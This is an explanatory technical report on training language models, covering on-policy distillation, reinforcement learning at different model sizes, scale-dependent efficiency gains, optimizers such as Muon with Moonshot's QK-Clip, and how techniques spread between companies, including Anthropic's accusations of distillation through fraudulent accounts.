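The method can also work with few prompts. In another test, Lu trained the student on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem, and the student roughly matched its teacher on the AIME. With reinforcement learning, a model that repeats one problem so many times often memorises the answer.

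### The Qwen3 comparison

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two ways of building a reasoning model. The largest models went through four stages of post-training, two of which were reinforcement learning. Six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, learned from the large ones, with either the 32-billion-parameter or the 235-billion-parameter model as the teacher. They were trained first by SFT on the teachers' text and then by on-policy distillation.

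To test the second step, the Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter student that had finished SFT and trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another with on-policy distillation, using only math and coding prompts for both.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teachers' text | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
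| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Or on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation beat reinforcement learning on every test, by 10 percentage points on the 2025 AIME and 2 on graduate-level science. The Qwen team adds that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve at all. With 64 attempts per problem, the share that the student solved at least once rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on the 2024 AIME and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the 2025 one, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. Each contest has only 30 problems, so each gain is one more problem solved.

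The GPU hours exclude training the teacher. That is reasonable for a developer that wants a large model anyway and can use it to teach six small ones, but a group that had to build a teacher first would not save those hours. The comparison is also between learning from a much stronger model and learning alone, so it is weak evidence about which method would produce the best flagship model.

The report elsewhere applies the one-tenth figure to the whole four-stage process, but the published numbers support it only for this narrower test. The Qwen team used the same two steps again for the small models in its vision-language family, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

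### The Thinking Machines comparison

In October 2025 Lu set out to reproduce the result with open tools. Lu started with Qwen3-8B-Base after SFT on 400,000 prompts from the OpenThoughts data. This model scored 60% on the 2024 AIME, and Lu compared ways of raising the score to 70%. On-policy distillation took about 150 steps and 77,000 prompts. The table counts arithmetic operations.

| Route from 60% to 70% | Student's operations | Teacher's operations |
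|---|---|---|
| More SFT, up to about 2 million prompts | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ |

On-policy distillation takes about one-ninth as much compute as training on the teacher's answers if someone has already published those answers, as in this case, and about one-thirtieth as much if the developer has to generate them.

Lu didn't train on all 2 million prompts. Lu estimated that figure by extending the trend from the first 400,000, and acknowledges that the trend might not have held. Lu also didn't run reinforcement learning for this comparison, and used the Qwen team's figures instead.

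The thirtyfold reduction in compute also applies only to the last ten points. The SFT that came first used about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, including the teacher's, several times more than the distillation that followed. Lu's figures imply that, counted from the base model, the route with distillation used roughly a quarter of the other route's compute.

The choice of teacher also complicates the cost figures. Lu counted the cost of running the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 but used Qwen3-8B, which performed slightly better as a teacher. This makes the distillation look more expensive than it was. But the Qwen team had distilled Qwen3-8B from larger models, so Lu's student had a teacher of its own size whose skill came from a long and costly process that the table doesn't include.

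Lu also used the method to restore a skill that a model had partly lost in training. Lu trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of a company's internal documents and ordinary chat. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Lu then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, on prompts unrelated to the documents. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the score on the documents rose to 41%.

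### When it fails

Other groups have reported both large gains and collapses, and ULab UIUC's *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* calls the published findings "wildly inconsistent". Li and colleagues looked for the conditions under which the method succeeds or fails, using mathematics problems and student models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

In their clearest experiment, the student was the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's text. One teacher was the 7-billion-parameter version of that model, and the other was JustRL-1.5B, which researchers had made by giving the student more reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter teacher was slightly better at mathematics than JustRL, but the student learned nothing from it. With JustRL as the teacher, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between the two.

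Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher must have learned something the student hasn't. The two sibling models had trained on the same text from R1, and the larger one had only learned it better, while JustRL had learned something new through reinforcement learning.

Teacher and student must also reason in similar ways. The researchers trained copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter base model with two different 4-billion-parameter teachers that had roughly equal scores. The better teacher, which they had trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, had a style closer to the student's. Its student was still ahead at the end of training.

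On-policy distillation can make a model worse. When the researchers trained JustRL with its own earlier version as the teacher, it lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. It fell to about the same level with the 7-billion-parameter sibling as the teacher, although that teacher scored slightly higher than JustRL. Test scores are therefore as poor a guide to choosing a teacher here as they are in SFT on written reasoning.

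Comparing the two models token by token helps explain this. At each position, the researchers listed each model's 16 most probable tokens. In a successful run, the overlap between the two lists rose from about 72% to over 91%, while in a failed run it barely changed. The shared tokens accounted for 97% to 99% of each model's probability. Training on these alone worked almost as well as training on the student's full list, and training on the others was much less effective.

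So on-policy distillation mostly adjusts the balance between tokens that the student already considers likely, because the formula for the push multiplies everything by the student's own probability. In the three-token example, suppose the student had given B a probability of only 0.001 and A 0.899. The teacher still gives B 0.7, but the push towards B would be just 0.008, compared with 0.699 under forward KL. A student that never writes the right kind of step can't learn it efficiently from grades on its own writing.

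The researchers' first remedy is to run SFT on the teacher's text before the on-policy stage, as the Qwen team did. A student first trained on 200,000 of the teacher's answers improved more smoothly and finished well ahead of one that started without that step. But it had also received much more training, which could account for part of its lead.

The second is to use prompts like those in the teacher's own post-training. Rewording only the instructions around the mathematics problems to match the teacher's training improved the results. Using the problems the teacher was trained on also helped, but it made the student's answers less varied, so Li and colleagues recommend mixing in other problems.

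### The doubt about long tasks

As the student drifts further in a long answer, the teacher's grades also become less reliable, because the teacher has to grade text that it would never have written.

Li and colleagues trained a student with six limits on the length of its answers. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. At 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, training became unstable late in the run. The instability began at the ends of the answers and spread towards the beginning.

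The researchers also had the teacher take over partway through the student's answers. The teacher's chance of getting the problem right was 37 percentage points higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. The test used only answers longer than 16,000 tokens, which may include an unusual number where the student had gone too far wrong to recover. Even so, the result raises doubts about using the method alone for jobs such as long coding sessions, where a model may write far more than 16,000 tokens. The researchers suggest combining token-by-token grades on short stretches with an ordinary reward for the whole task.

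### How much of the teacher's advice is useful

A teacher may prefer "four" to "4", or "therefore" to "so", and the loss treats these preferences the same way as corrections of mistakes. Armandpour and colleagues measured how often the teacher's guidance helps. At many points in a student's answers, they had the student repeatedly complete the answer from each plausible next token and counted how often it reached the right answer. They used these counts to determine the ideal push, then compared it with the teacher's push on a scale from −1 (opposite) to +1 (identical), with 0 meaning unrelated.

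The students had 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the tests were reading comprehension and general knowledge. On reading comprehension, the average was only about +0.03, with enormous variation from token to token. The advice was better when the student was heading for a wrong answer. For the larger student on reading comprehension, the average was 0.058 on failed attempts and 0.001 on successful ones, which suggests developers should give failed attempts more weight.

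These numbers describe the direction of a single update. The researchers didn't train any students on the advice, and a small average advantage can still add up over millions of tokens. The study is stronger evidence that much of the signal is noise than that the method fails.

### Can the student pass its teacher?

Ordinary on-policy distillation aims to match the teacher, so the teacher's ability is a natural ceiling. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, tried to get past it by exaggerating what the teacher had learned. Their target for the student is:

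log(target) = log(p) + (λ − 1) × (log(p) − log(r))

Here p is the teacher's probability and r is that of a reference model, usually the student before training. With λ = 1 this is ordinary on-policy distillation. A larger λ moves the student further in the direction from the reference to the teacher. In the three-token example, λ = 1.25 changes the target from 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to about 0.14, 0.77 and 0.09, after rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.

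The method worked when the teacher and student were the same size. The researchers used reinforcement learning to raise a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on four mathematics tests from 15.4% to 46.0%, then distilled the trained model back into the original. The student scored 46.5% with ordinary distillation and 48.0% with λ = 1.25. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher only to 46.9%, so extra training alone did not explain the student's lead. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable.

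Small students of a much larger, 30-billion-parameter teacher also improved, but stayed far below it. This table shows the students' average scores on the same four tests, on which the teacher averaged 59.7%.

| Training | 1.7-billion student | 4-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 15.4% |
| SFT on the teacher's text | 13.5% | 35.1% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.1% | 42.6% |
| On-policy distillation with λ = 1.25 | 25.4% | 45.3% |

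Most of the improvement over SFT came from letting the student write. Exaggerating the teacher's preferences added two or three points.

A small student can surpass a large teacher on a narrow task. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter student trained with a modified form of on-policy distillation beat its 8-billion-parameter teacher's score of 64.5% on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the same student improved, collapsed midway through training, and then recovered to a score below the teacher's.

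### The same model as its own teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher is the student model with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution. The student writes an answer without that information, the teacher grades it, and training shifts the student towards answers the teacher grades highly. This removes the need for a stronger model, and the teacher and student share a vocabulary and much of their style.

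Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, used this method for its coding model Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor built the model on the open-weight model Kimi 2.5. During a long task, the model may try to use a tool that doesn't exist. A reward at the end of the task does little to identify that one error among thousands of tokens. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint just before the mistake, computes the model's token probabilities with the hint, and trains the model to match them without it. At the same time, Cursor continues ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole task.

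Armandpour and colleagues found that their smallest student got better feedback from itself, with a correct solution as a hint, than from models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. For the larger student, the best teacher depended on the test, and a summary of the solution helped more than the full text. Many of these differences were within the margin of error. The researchers also cite Kim and colleagues (2026), who found that detailed hints can train a model to stop expressing uncertainty, which made it worse at unfamiliar problems.

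## Which methods work only at certain model sizes

Distillation gives a small model an ability that another method produced in a large one, even though that method might have failed on the small model. Reinforcement learning made R1, which has 671 billion parameters, a strong reasoner, but DeepSeek's early attempts to use it on two much smaller models failed. Other methods help less as models grow.

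### Reinforcement learning without a teacher

Before R1, DeepSeek built R1-Zero by running RLVR directly on its 671-billion-parameter base model, without any example answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes earlier attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, but neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. As their answers got longer, these models began to repeat themselves and did not make good use of the extra reasoning. DeepSeek then moved to models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters and saw large gains.

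Part of the reason may be that, in RLVR, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question during training. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. That chance falls to 15% at a success rate of 1%, and to under 2% at 0.1%. A weak model therefore spends most of its compute on attempts that teach it nothing. This doesn't explain the repetition, which looks more like the drift that affects small students after SFT on long reasoning.

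DeepSeek then compared direct reinforcement learning with distillation at 32 billion parameters. It trained one Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science. The other model was the 32-billion-parameter student that learned from text R1 had generated.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
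| SFT on R1's text | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Distillation beat direct reinforcement learning by almost 26 percentage points on the AIME, but by less than 3 on the easier MATH-500. Direct reinforcement learning still did about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's early reasoning model, which scored 50.0% on the AIME. So reinforcement learning worked at this size, but a developer that already had R1 could get much better results by distilling from it. The comparison doesn't include the cost of training R1.

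There doesn't seem to be a fixed size below which direct reinforcement learning fails. DeepSeek also tried it on Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba had released that model in August 2024, before the first public reasoning model, so its training text couldn't have included such a model's reasoning. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-following version. Qwen2-Math was already specialised in mathematics, which may be why it succeeded where DeepSeek's other 7-billion-parameter model failed. But R1's 7-billion-parameter student scored far higher, at 55.5%.

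### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Small models have done much better when reinforcement learning follows distillation. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for two 1.5-billion-parameter models, JustRL and QuestA, before and after reinforcement learning. JustRL started as the smallest model distilled from R1, and QuestA started as a reasoning model from the Nemotron family.

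| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL | 28.5% | 51.3% | 24.0% | 37.5% |
| QuestA | 61.8% | 72.5% | 49.5% | 62.3% |

QuestA roughly matches R1's 32-billion-parameter student on the 2024 contest with about a twentieth of the parameters. According to its title, the earlier DeepScaleR project (2025), cited in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), used reinforcement learning to make a 1.5-billion-parameter model outperform OpenAI's o1-preview.

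These results show that reinforcement learning can help small models, and DeepSeek never claimed otherwise. It left reinforcement learning out of its student models' training to show what distillation could do alone, and wrote that adding it could improve them substantially. The JustRL and QuestA models could already reason at length when their reinforcement learning began, so their results don't contradict the 32-billion-parameter comparison, which started from a base model.

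Small models have also improved at longer practical tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six fully open models (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, discussed below). The 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models score much higher than similarly sized open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. But the developers rebuilt every stage from pretraining onwards, so we can't tell from the scores how much of that lead came from reinforcement learning.

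Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, doubts that small models need a recipe built around large-scale reinforcement learning, as R1's was. In Interconnects' 2026 podcast *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, he says he thinks R1's recipe has a higher ceiling than Olmo's, which added reasoning to an existing recipe, but he isn't sure it is useful at Olmo's sizes, from about 7 to 30 billion parameters. Timbers agrees, but notes that reinforcement learning seems to keep improving models as developers add compute.

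The evidence mostly favours Lambert. Distillation beat reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion parameters and the Qwen team's at 8 billion, and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had nearly all of its contest mathematics ability before RLVR began. JustRL and QuestA are the best evidence on the other side, because reinforcement learning added 11 to 23 points to their scores on AIME 2024. These results suggest that a developer should give a small model plenty of reinforcement learning after a teacher has taught it to reason, which is still a different recipe from using reinforcement learning as the source of the reasoning. The case for R1's recipe is stronger for a developer who has no suitable teacher or is trying to build a model better than any existing teacher.

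### Gains that appear only with more compute

Pretraining methods can also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which inventions made language model training more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated at 22,000 times.

Gundlach and colleagues measured efficiency by the compute needed to reach a given loss. If an old method needs C operations and a new one needs C ÷ f(C), then f(C) is the new method's gain. Most earlier work treated f as a constant for each invention, but they allowed it to change with C.

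Researchers first swapped individual components in a tiny model of 3.6 million parameters. Most swaps made little difference. A newer activation function, which is part of the arithmetic inside each layer, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order improved it by a factor of 1.44. Changing the schedule for the size of training steps changed efficiency by less than 5%.

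The gains also didn't multiply. Reverting four components of a modern model one at a time suggested a combined gain of 3.43x, but reverting all four together gave only 1.33x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. A forecaster who multiplies the gains from separate papers will overestimate the combined gain in the same way.

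Even with published estimates for better data, better tokenisation and mixtures of experts added in, they could account for a gain of only about 76 at small scale. Much of the rest came from one change of design. Before 2017 most language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. Transformers, which nearly all current models use, can look back at every earlier token directly. The researchers trained both kinds at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

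loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−b)

- C is the number of operations used in training.
- 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A is 39.7 for the LSTM and 74.9 for an early Transformer.
- b is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for the Transformer.

The larger b means that the Transformer gains more from each increase in compute. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer:

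| Transformer's operations | LSTM's compute ÷ Transformer's compute |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6.5 |
| 10¹⁶ | 14 |
| 10¹⁷ | 29 |
| 1.3 × 10²² (a large 2023 model) | about 1,400 |

If a researcher had measured a gain of 6.5 at 10¹⁵ operations and assumed it would stay the same, their forecast for 2023 would have been too low by a factor of more than 200. The gain roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, so a very important invention looks only moderately good in a small experiment.

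The other change that depends on scale is in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Under an influential 2020 rule from Kaplan and colleagues, most extra compute went into making models bigger. For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, the rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, or less than one token per parameter. The rule now in common use, known as "Chinchilla", gives about 20 tokens per parameter. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to it gave a 3.7-fold gain at that scale, and that the gain grows with larger budgets.

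Altogether they estimate a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. The two scale-dependent changes account for a factor of 1,309. Because gains multiply, they compare logarithms, and log 1,309 is 88% of log 3,360, so the two changes make up 88% of the total on that scale. A developer that trained only small models would have seen far less of this progress.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The largest experiments used roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a large 2023 model. Changing the gap between the two values of b by a quarter, while holding fixed the loss measured at 10¹⁶ operations, can move the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might perform closer to a Transformer.

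The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers, all using mixtures of experts. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. A trend in "algorithmic progress" is therefore of little use for predicting future models unless the forecaster names the baseline.

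*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the idea to forecasts in which AI takes over AI research. The usual model multiplies the quality of algorithms by the amount of training compute, so better algorithms always help. In the paper's extreme alternative, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them, so even a sudden leap in algorithms could not take full effect until more hardware was available.

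### Gains that shrink as models grow

An optimizer is the rule that turns the errors on each batch of text into changes to the parameters. AdamW has been the usual choice for years, although many papers have reported that a new optimizer trains models 1.4 to 2 times faster. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models of 130 million, 300 million and 520 million parameters, and only the leading candidates at 1.2 billion. They trained most of the models on one, two, four and eight times the Chinchilla amount of data.

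They spent much of their effort tuning each optimizer, varying one setting at a time, keeping any change that noticeably lowered the loss, and repeating until nothing helped. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe doubled its speed on a 100-million-parameter model. Many of the reported twofold speedups came from comparison with a badly tuned AdamW.

No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The best ones, including Muon, adjust whole matrices of parameters together instead of treating each parameter separately. Their speedup fell from about 1.4 times at the smallest model size to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where they no longer improved scores on ordinary tests. The 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on the most data averaged 67.15% on those tests with AdamW and 66.98% with Muon.

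A developer that had tested only the smallest model would have planned for too few training tokens. AdamW needed 193 billion tokens for the largest run at 1.2 billion parameters. With a speedup of 1.4, the new optimizer would match that run using 138 billion tokens. At the measured speedup of 1.1, it would need 175 billion, 27% more than planned.

The ranking also depended on the amount of data. Muon was best with one to four times the Chinchilla amount, but two other matrix-based optimizers, Soap and Kron, did better at eight times. Some optimizers that led early in a run fell behind by the end, so comparing unfinished runs could give the wrong ranking.

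Wen and colleagues then fitted curves to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla amount of data. That model size is almost six times the largest they tested. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found that Muon did worse as models grew, but that a variant called D-Muon kept performing well in every setting tested. It also ranked two other optimizers, AdEMAMix and MARS, well ahead of the rest at 720 million parameters. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the studies largely to batch size and tuning. Small experiments can therefore rank optimizers differently even before anyone scales them up.

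### How Muon reached a trillion parameters

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) credits Muon to a 2024 blog post by Keller Jordan and colleagues. Muon became known through speed runs, which are competitions to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. By July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot had used it to train Kimi K2, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

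For each matrix of parameters W, Moonshot's version does the following at every step:

M = μ × (previous M) + G

O = orthogonalised M × 0.2 × √(the larger dimension of W)

new W = W − η × (O + λ × W)

- G is the gradient, the direction in which changing W would raise the loss fastest.
- M is a running total of recent gradients, with older ones fading at a rate set by μ.
- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.
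- λ is the weight decay, which keeps the parameters from growing too large.

Orthogonalising makes the update about equally strong in every direction. If M were a two-by-two matrix with 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the ordinary update would be a hundred times stronger in the first direction than in the second. Orthogonalising turns both numbers into roughly 1, so the model also learns from patterns that produce weak gradients.

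*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Muon had clearly beaten AdamW in Moonshot's earlier experiments at equal compute and model size. Then Moonshot tried it on a model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, and ran into trouble in the attention layers, where a Transformer decides how much each token should draw on earlier ones. Each layer has several attention heads, which make this decision separately. A head gives every pair of tokens a score:

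score = (q · k) ÷ √d

Here q and k are lists of d numbers that the head computes from the two tokens, using the parameter matrices W_q and W_k. The head then converts the scores into weights with an exponential, so a score 10 points higher gets about 22,000 times the weight. In the test run the largest scores soon passed 1,000. Scores that high usually make training unstable, with sudden jumps in the loss and sometimes complete failure. Moonshot saw the problem more often with Muon than with AdamW.

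Existing remedies didn't fit. One caps the scores after the head has computed them, which leaves q and k free to keep growing. Another rescales q and k directly, but it doesn't work with the memory-saving form of attention in Kimi K2. Moonshot therefore invented QK-Clip, which shrinks the parameters that produce the scores:

1. After each update, find the largest score S that each head produced on that batch.
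2. If S is at most 100, leave the head alone.
3. Otherwise compute γ = 100 ÷ S, and multiply both W_q and W_k by √γ.

If a head's largest score is 400, then γ is 0.25 and each matrix is halved. The same pair of tokens would then score 400 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 100. In Kimi K2, the parts of the matrices that encode position are handled slightly differently. Moonshot clips each head separately because only a few heads have the problem.

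During Kimi K2's training, the largest scores quickly hit the limit of 100, then fell to a normal range after about 30% of the run without further adjustment. The model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with no jumps in the loss. In Moonshot's smaller experiments, clipping did not harm performance.

Kimi K2 shows that Muon can train a trillion-parameter model if the attention scores are kept from growing too large. It is weaker evidence of how much compute Muon saves at that size, because Moonshot didn't train a comparable model with AdamW. It also doesn't directly test the prediction by Wen and colleagues, which was for a model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Kimi K2 was trained on about 15 tokens per total parameter, but nearly 500 per active parameter. Wen and colleagues found that Muon's advantage over AdamW grows with more data and shrinks with more parameters, so it isn't obvious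 which effect would be larger for Kimi K2.

Moonshot kept using Muon in a model more than twice as large. *Kimi K3*, a set of notes by Diogenes / Oratis on Moonshot's July 2026 technical report, lists a version called Per-Head Muon in a model with 2.78 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. The continued use suggests that the company still finds the method worthwhile, but it doesn't show how large the gain is.

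### Reusing a small model's reinforcement learning

Muon's users had to run it again on each larger model. Feng and colleagues instead tried running reinforcement learning on a small model and transferring what it learned to a larger one. They did this because reinforcement learning requires a model to write a great many attempts, which takes more compute on a large model.

Ordinary on-policy distillation is a poor way to do this, because the larger model may already be better than its teacher. R1's 7-billion-parameter student scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, and distillation from JustRL, which scored 51.3%, pulled it down to about 50%. Feng and colleagues therefore transfer only the change that reinforcement learning made to the small model. Their method, Direct On-Policy Distillation, has the student write answers and scores each token by

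score = log(a) − log(b)

where a is the small model's probability for that token after reinforcement learning and b is its probability before. A penalty keeps the student close to its own starting point. In the ideal case, training moves the student to

target = s × (a ÷ b)^(1/α), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

where s is the student's original probability and α is the strength of the penalty.

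Suppose a solution can begin in two ways, one good and one bad. Reinforcement learning raises the small model's probability of the good start from 0.2 to 0.4, but the larger student already gives it 0.7. Copying the small model would pull the student down towards 0.4. With α = 1, the new method doubles the weight of the good start, giving 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and multiplies the weight of the bad start by 0.6 ÷ 0.8, giving 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. After rescaling, the good start has a probability of 0.86.

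The table shows the results of transferring what JustRL had learned.

| Student | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% | 65.6% | 68.8% |
| R1's 7-billion student | 56.7% | 63.1% | 40.5% | 48.8% |

The last two students improved even though they had started ahead of JustRL. Feng and colleagues also transferred QuestA's training to two students, and both improved. Li and colleagues found that ordinary on-policy distillation works when the student's likely tokens increasingly overlap with the teacher's. But here the Qwen students improved while that overlap stayed fairly low, which fits the idea that they were learning the change rather than copying the teacher.

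Each transfer takes little compute. The one for Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight processors, while another team, Polaris, needed at least a week on 32 processors to reach a similar score by running reinforcement learning on that model directly. But the four hours don't include the reinforcement learning on the smaller model that the transfer started from. A fuller comparison used models distilled from R1, where 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 320 on the 7-billion one. Training the small model and then transferring the result therefore took about half as long as training the larger one directly, and it gave a better score on the 2025 AIME. A developer with several larger models could save more by transferring from the same small model to all of them.

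The signal becomes unreliable when the student writes text that neither version of the small model would have written. Training on the first 2,000 tokens of each answer worked better than training on 6,000, with average AIME scores of 48.8% and 45.6% in one test. The best penalty strength differed between model pairs. The largest student had 7 billion parameters, less than five times its teacher's size, and all the reported tests were contest mathematics. A frontier developer would want to transfer training across a much larger size gap, and to tasks such as long coding sessions, where a useful signal from the first 2,000 tokens may not be enough.

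## How techniques and capabilities pass between companies

A developer that transfers a technique or capability between its own models has both models' parameters, the code, the data and the people who did the work, while a rival has only what it can read or download, the people it can hire and the access it can buy.

### Published reports and shared software

Published reports mostly spread techniques rather than capabilities. DeepSeek published R1's parameters and described how it trained the model, but did not release the training data or code. Hugging Face's *open-r1* project set out to use that description to recreate the missing data and code.

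Ideas can spread slowly this way. In late 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, proposed a design called Hyper-Connections, which replaces the single path that carries information through a Transformer's layers with several parallel ones. In a December 2026 speech published by ITHome, Zhu Wenjia, who leads post-training work at ByteDance, said that the design made a mixture-of-experts model train 1.8 times as fast, and that DeepSeek later developed its own version and used it in V4, well over a year after ByteDance's proposal.

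A company may be unable to afford a method even after it is published. Synthetic data is widely known to help, for example, but few companies can afford to make as much as the leading American laboratories are thought to use. Zhu cites industry guesses that these laboratories pretrain on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times as much as Chinese companies use, and that models wrote at least half of that text. Producing 100 trillion good tokens might mean generating 1,000 trillion and discarding the rest.

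When a company shares its software, others get a working version of a technique, including the engineering details that reports leave out. In 2024, ByteDance released VeRL, a program for running reinforcement learning on many processors. Zhu says few people saw its value at first, but it became one of the standard open tools for this work. A team that uses such a tool still needs processors and practice problems for the model, but it can try a new algorithm without first building the system to run it.

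### Downloadable models

A rival that downloads an open-weight model gets its capabilities directly. The model is also a better teacher for distillation than a closed model can be, because the rival can read the token probabilities that soft labels and on-policy distillation require.

American developers use this channel too. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, NVIDIA's Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (Stratechery, July 2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson writes that Thinking Machines used Chinese models to prepare its own open-weight model for reinforcement learning.

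Licences and size are the main obstacles. In *Open models recap*, a podcast from the same month, Lambert and Brand mention that Tencent's licences used to exclude users in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. They also say that loading Kimi K3 takes a whole server of top-end processors, so fine-tuning it will require a lot of engineering. Companies can also stop releasing their models' parameters, as Alibaba did with its best models for part of 2026 before promising to release those of Qwen3.8 Max.

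A company that downloads a model gets its parameters but not the training data, the reward programs or the order of the training stages. It can therefore copy the model's abilities and still be unable to build the next version.

### People who change jobs

Developers know things that never appear in their reports, such as which experiments failed or what a training run looks like shortly before it goes wrong. Engineers take that knowledge with them when they move to another company. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law limit what they may pass on, and some of it is useful only with their old employer's systems.

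Outsiders can't easily measure how much know-how new leaders bring to a company. Brand points out that Tencent got new leadership and then released a strong model with about 250 billion parameters. But new leaders may also bring new budgets and priorities, so the better model is weak evidence of how much they taught the company.

### A rival's answers

Any customer of a closed model can collect its answers and train another model on them, but the main American companies forbid using the answers to build competing models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes such use from authorised distillation, which takes place inside one company or under a permissive licence. In written testimony to the US Senate, Helen Toner (2026) describes the companies' complaint as breach of contract.

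In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September Anthropic was accusing at least seven Chinese companies and reporting much larger numbers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these totals:

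| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | June and July |

Alibaba's total is nearly 190 times the number of samples that DeepSeek used to train its R1 students. But the totals count exchanges with Claude, not training examples. One exchange may be a single step in a long task, and a developer may discard many answers. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude for engineering work, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude.

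Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that Moonshot, one of the accused companies, denied in July that Kimi K3 was the product of distillation. In September OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to a July campaign of 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, but said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded.

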